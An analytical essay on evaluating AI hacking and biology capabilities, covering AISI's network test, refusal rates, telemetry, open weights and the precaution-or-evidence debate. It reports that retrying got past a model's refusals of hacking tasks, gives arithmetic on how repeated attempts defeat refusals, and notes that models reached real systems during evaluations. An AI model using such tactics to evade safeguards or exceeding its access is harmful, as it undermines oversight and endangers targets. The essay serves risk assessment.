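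- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold.
- The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

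Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about the model's success rate on this network. A model that solved it 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. The twelve runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all attacked the same one.

The result also doesn't show that the models could take over a company that was watching for them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on shorter tasks. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol scored 94%, so someone who looked only at those scores would not have expected Sol to fail every run on Zero Energy. But the two scored about the same on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Astra seems much better than Sol at finding a way through a network, but that advantage might matter less where defenders catch most intruders.

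OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its framework. A model can qualify for that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it had no success against fully hardened targets. The findings may be compatible, since a network that follows good security practice can still be easier to attack than Irregular's hardest targets.

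AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the model's skill, because better elicitation could reveal more. But the result doesn't set a minimum for the danger from the public version, which has safeguards, or for success against a monitored network. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, and to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it. A follower that also solved Zero Energy would have matched Astra under the test conditions, but the comparison still wouldn't show whether defenders would detect either model.

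### Telemetry as a safeguard

Telemetry makes a product more useful and helps its developer catch misuse. The developer of a hosted model can see requests as they arrive, block some of them, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. When V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers usually got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

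Monitoring matters because refusals alone don't stop someone who can keep trying. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an attacker about a 99% chance of at least one answer. But OpenAI can notice 50 suspicious requests. It refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, and has expanded what its monitoring systems examine for those accounts. If the attacker used a downloaded model instead, nobody else would see the attempts.

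A lack of telemetry from users can make an open-weight model less useful to customers, but it can also make the model more dangerous to the public, because the developer can't see who is misusing it. An assessor who discounts the model because its developer learns little from users should also consider this danger.

Hosting a model doesn't remove the risk, since illegal resellers can hide who is sending the requests and monitoring fails if harmful requests look ordinary. The target's own logs still help, because they record the intrusion whichever model the attacker uses.

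### Automated cyberattack

For an attacker, tool integration is the most important of the four ingredients, and many attackers already have it. The NCSC says they are using AI agent software written for authorised practice attacks. It named Artex as the most prominent of these programs, and Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. Attackers need a user feedback loop much less, because they can often see for themselves whether an exploit worked.

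Attackers do not always need much skill. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The NCSC likewise found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting in November were not new. A follower's model may therefore be almost as dangerous as the leader's against poorly defended targets, even if the leader's is clearly better on hard tests.

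Attempts are also cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 500 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $84,000, which a well-funded gang could afford. With V4 Pro, a much less capable model, 500 runs of AISI's earlier network test would cost about $600. An assessor should hardly discount a follower's model when targets are poorly watched, but when they are closely watched, the discount should depend on how often defenders catch the attacks.

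Tests with an active security team would provide better evidence on this than more runs of Zero Energy. So would incident records that included failed attacks and how defenders noticed them. If good security teams stopped nearly all AI-run attacks early, an assessor could give missing parts much more weight.

### Hands-on biology

In the laboratory, deployment experience matters most, along with the manual skill that a model can't supply. Trained scientists have more of both than beginners. In Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI did not complete the core workflow more often than novices without it.

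Attempts in biology are also slow. Active Site gave each novice eight weeks, while a hacking agent can finish a run in hours. Anyone trying to misuse biology needs materials and a place to work, which give other people a chance to notice. Risk assessments should therefore assume that each group gets closer to five attempts than 500, and give missing parts more weight than they would in hacking. The risk still matters, because a hundred groups making five attempts each would make 500 in total, and a single success could do enormous harm.

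METR notes that the trial may have understated what the models could do in real life. Participants may have used the models poorly, and other companies can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Someone misusing a model outside the trial might also have more time to learn than Active Site's participants did.

A trial with 2026 models would provide the most direct new evidence. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A trial of people with laboratory training might matter even more. If participants in neither trial gained much, assessors could put less weight on the models' high scores on written biology questions.

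### A company that relies on an AI defender

Suppose the company with the login page replaces the model that watches its network with a cheaper one that has the same benchmark scores. A careful assessor should assume that the new model will do less than its scores suggest until tests on the company's own network show otherwise. This is the opposite of the cautious assumption about an attacker's model, which is that it will do everything its scores suggest.

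When the company switches suppliers, it keeps its logs and its staff's knowledge but loses the benefit of what the old supplier learned from attacks on other customers. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC, similarly notes that evaluations in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance.

A missing connection can hurt a defender far more than its average performance suggests. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in AISI's earlier network, and the old system has a 10% chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, about 3% of intrusions will go entirely unnoticed. If the new system can't read half the logs and notices each step only 5% of the time, about 19% will go unnoticed, more than five times as many. The result could be even worse if attackers stay in the part of the network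 whose logs the new system can't read.

The NCSC's David Chismon warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, an attacker may not care if an AI agent crashes a company's server while trying to break in, but the company can't let its own agent crash the server while trying to stop the attack.

Before switching, the company could test both models on closed incidents and hire people to attack the network while each model was monitoring it. If the new model caught as many intrusions with no more false alarms, the company would have good evidence of operational parity for this job. It should also consider what would happen if its supplier withdrew a hosted model. The power to withdraw a model protects the public, but it is a risk for customers that depend on the model for security.

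### Precaution or evidence

People who assess dangerous capabilities disagree about what to assume when nobody has measured the real-world effect. Some would assume full elicitation, meaning that misusers will find good tools and get the best out of a model. Others would want evidence that people can do more harm with it.

The Code of Practice mostly favours precaution. It tells developers to leave a safety margin for imperfect elicitation and for the possibility that people will get round safeguards. METR adds that safeguards can take months to build, so a company that waits until a trial reveals a danger will have no safeguards ready.

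Evidence of real harm can also come late. In September, Martin reported that officials had not seen attacks rise to match the record number of software repairs. On 3 November, experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. An assessor who had insisted on evidence of harm would have learned of the increase about two months after it began. This doesn't show that the strongest models caused the rise, though, since the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

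There are also good arguments for requiring evidence. Experts who relied on high scores and their own judgement greatly overestimated how many of Active Site's novices would succeed, and METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. If assessors always assume the worst, they can't learn from such results. Precaution also has drawbacks. A safeguard that blocks advanced hacking requests also blocks people who need the answers to protect their own systems, and some organisations need open-weight models because their data must stay on site. Interconnects argues that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology while other countries kept building them.

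As a compromise, METR proposes that developers test every model with benchmarks and that researchers run in-depth trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean. METR limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. The developer of a hosted model can strengthen its safeguards after a worrying trial, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a trial six months later comes too late to change the decision to release them.

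Full elicitation is the better default for publishing the weights of a model with dangerous skills, and for any model that could help with cheap, repeatable attacks that defenders rarely notice. For a hosted model whose misuse would be slow and visible, it is more reasonable to base the strictness of safeguards on evidence of real-world effects. METR advises companies to think in advance about which trial results should trigger stronger safeguards. Assessors could also decide in advance which results would justify relaxing them.
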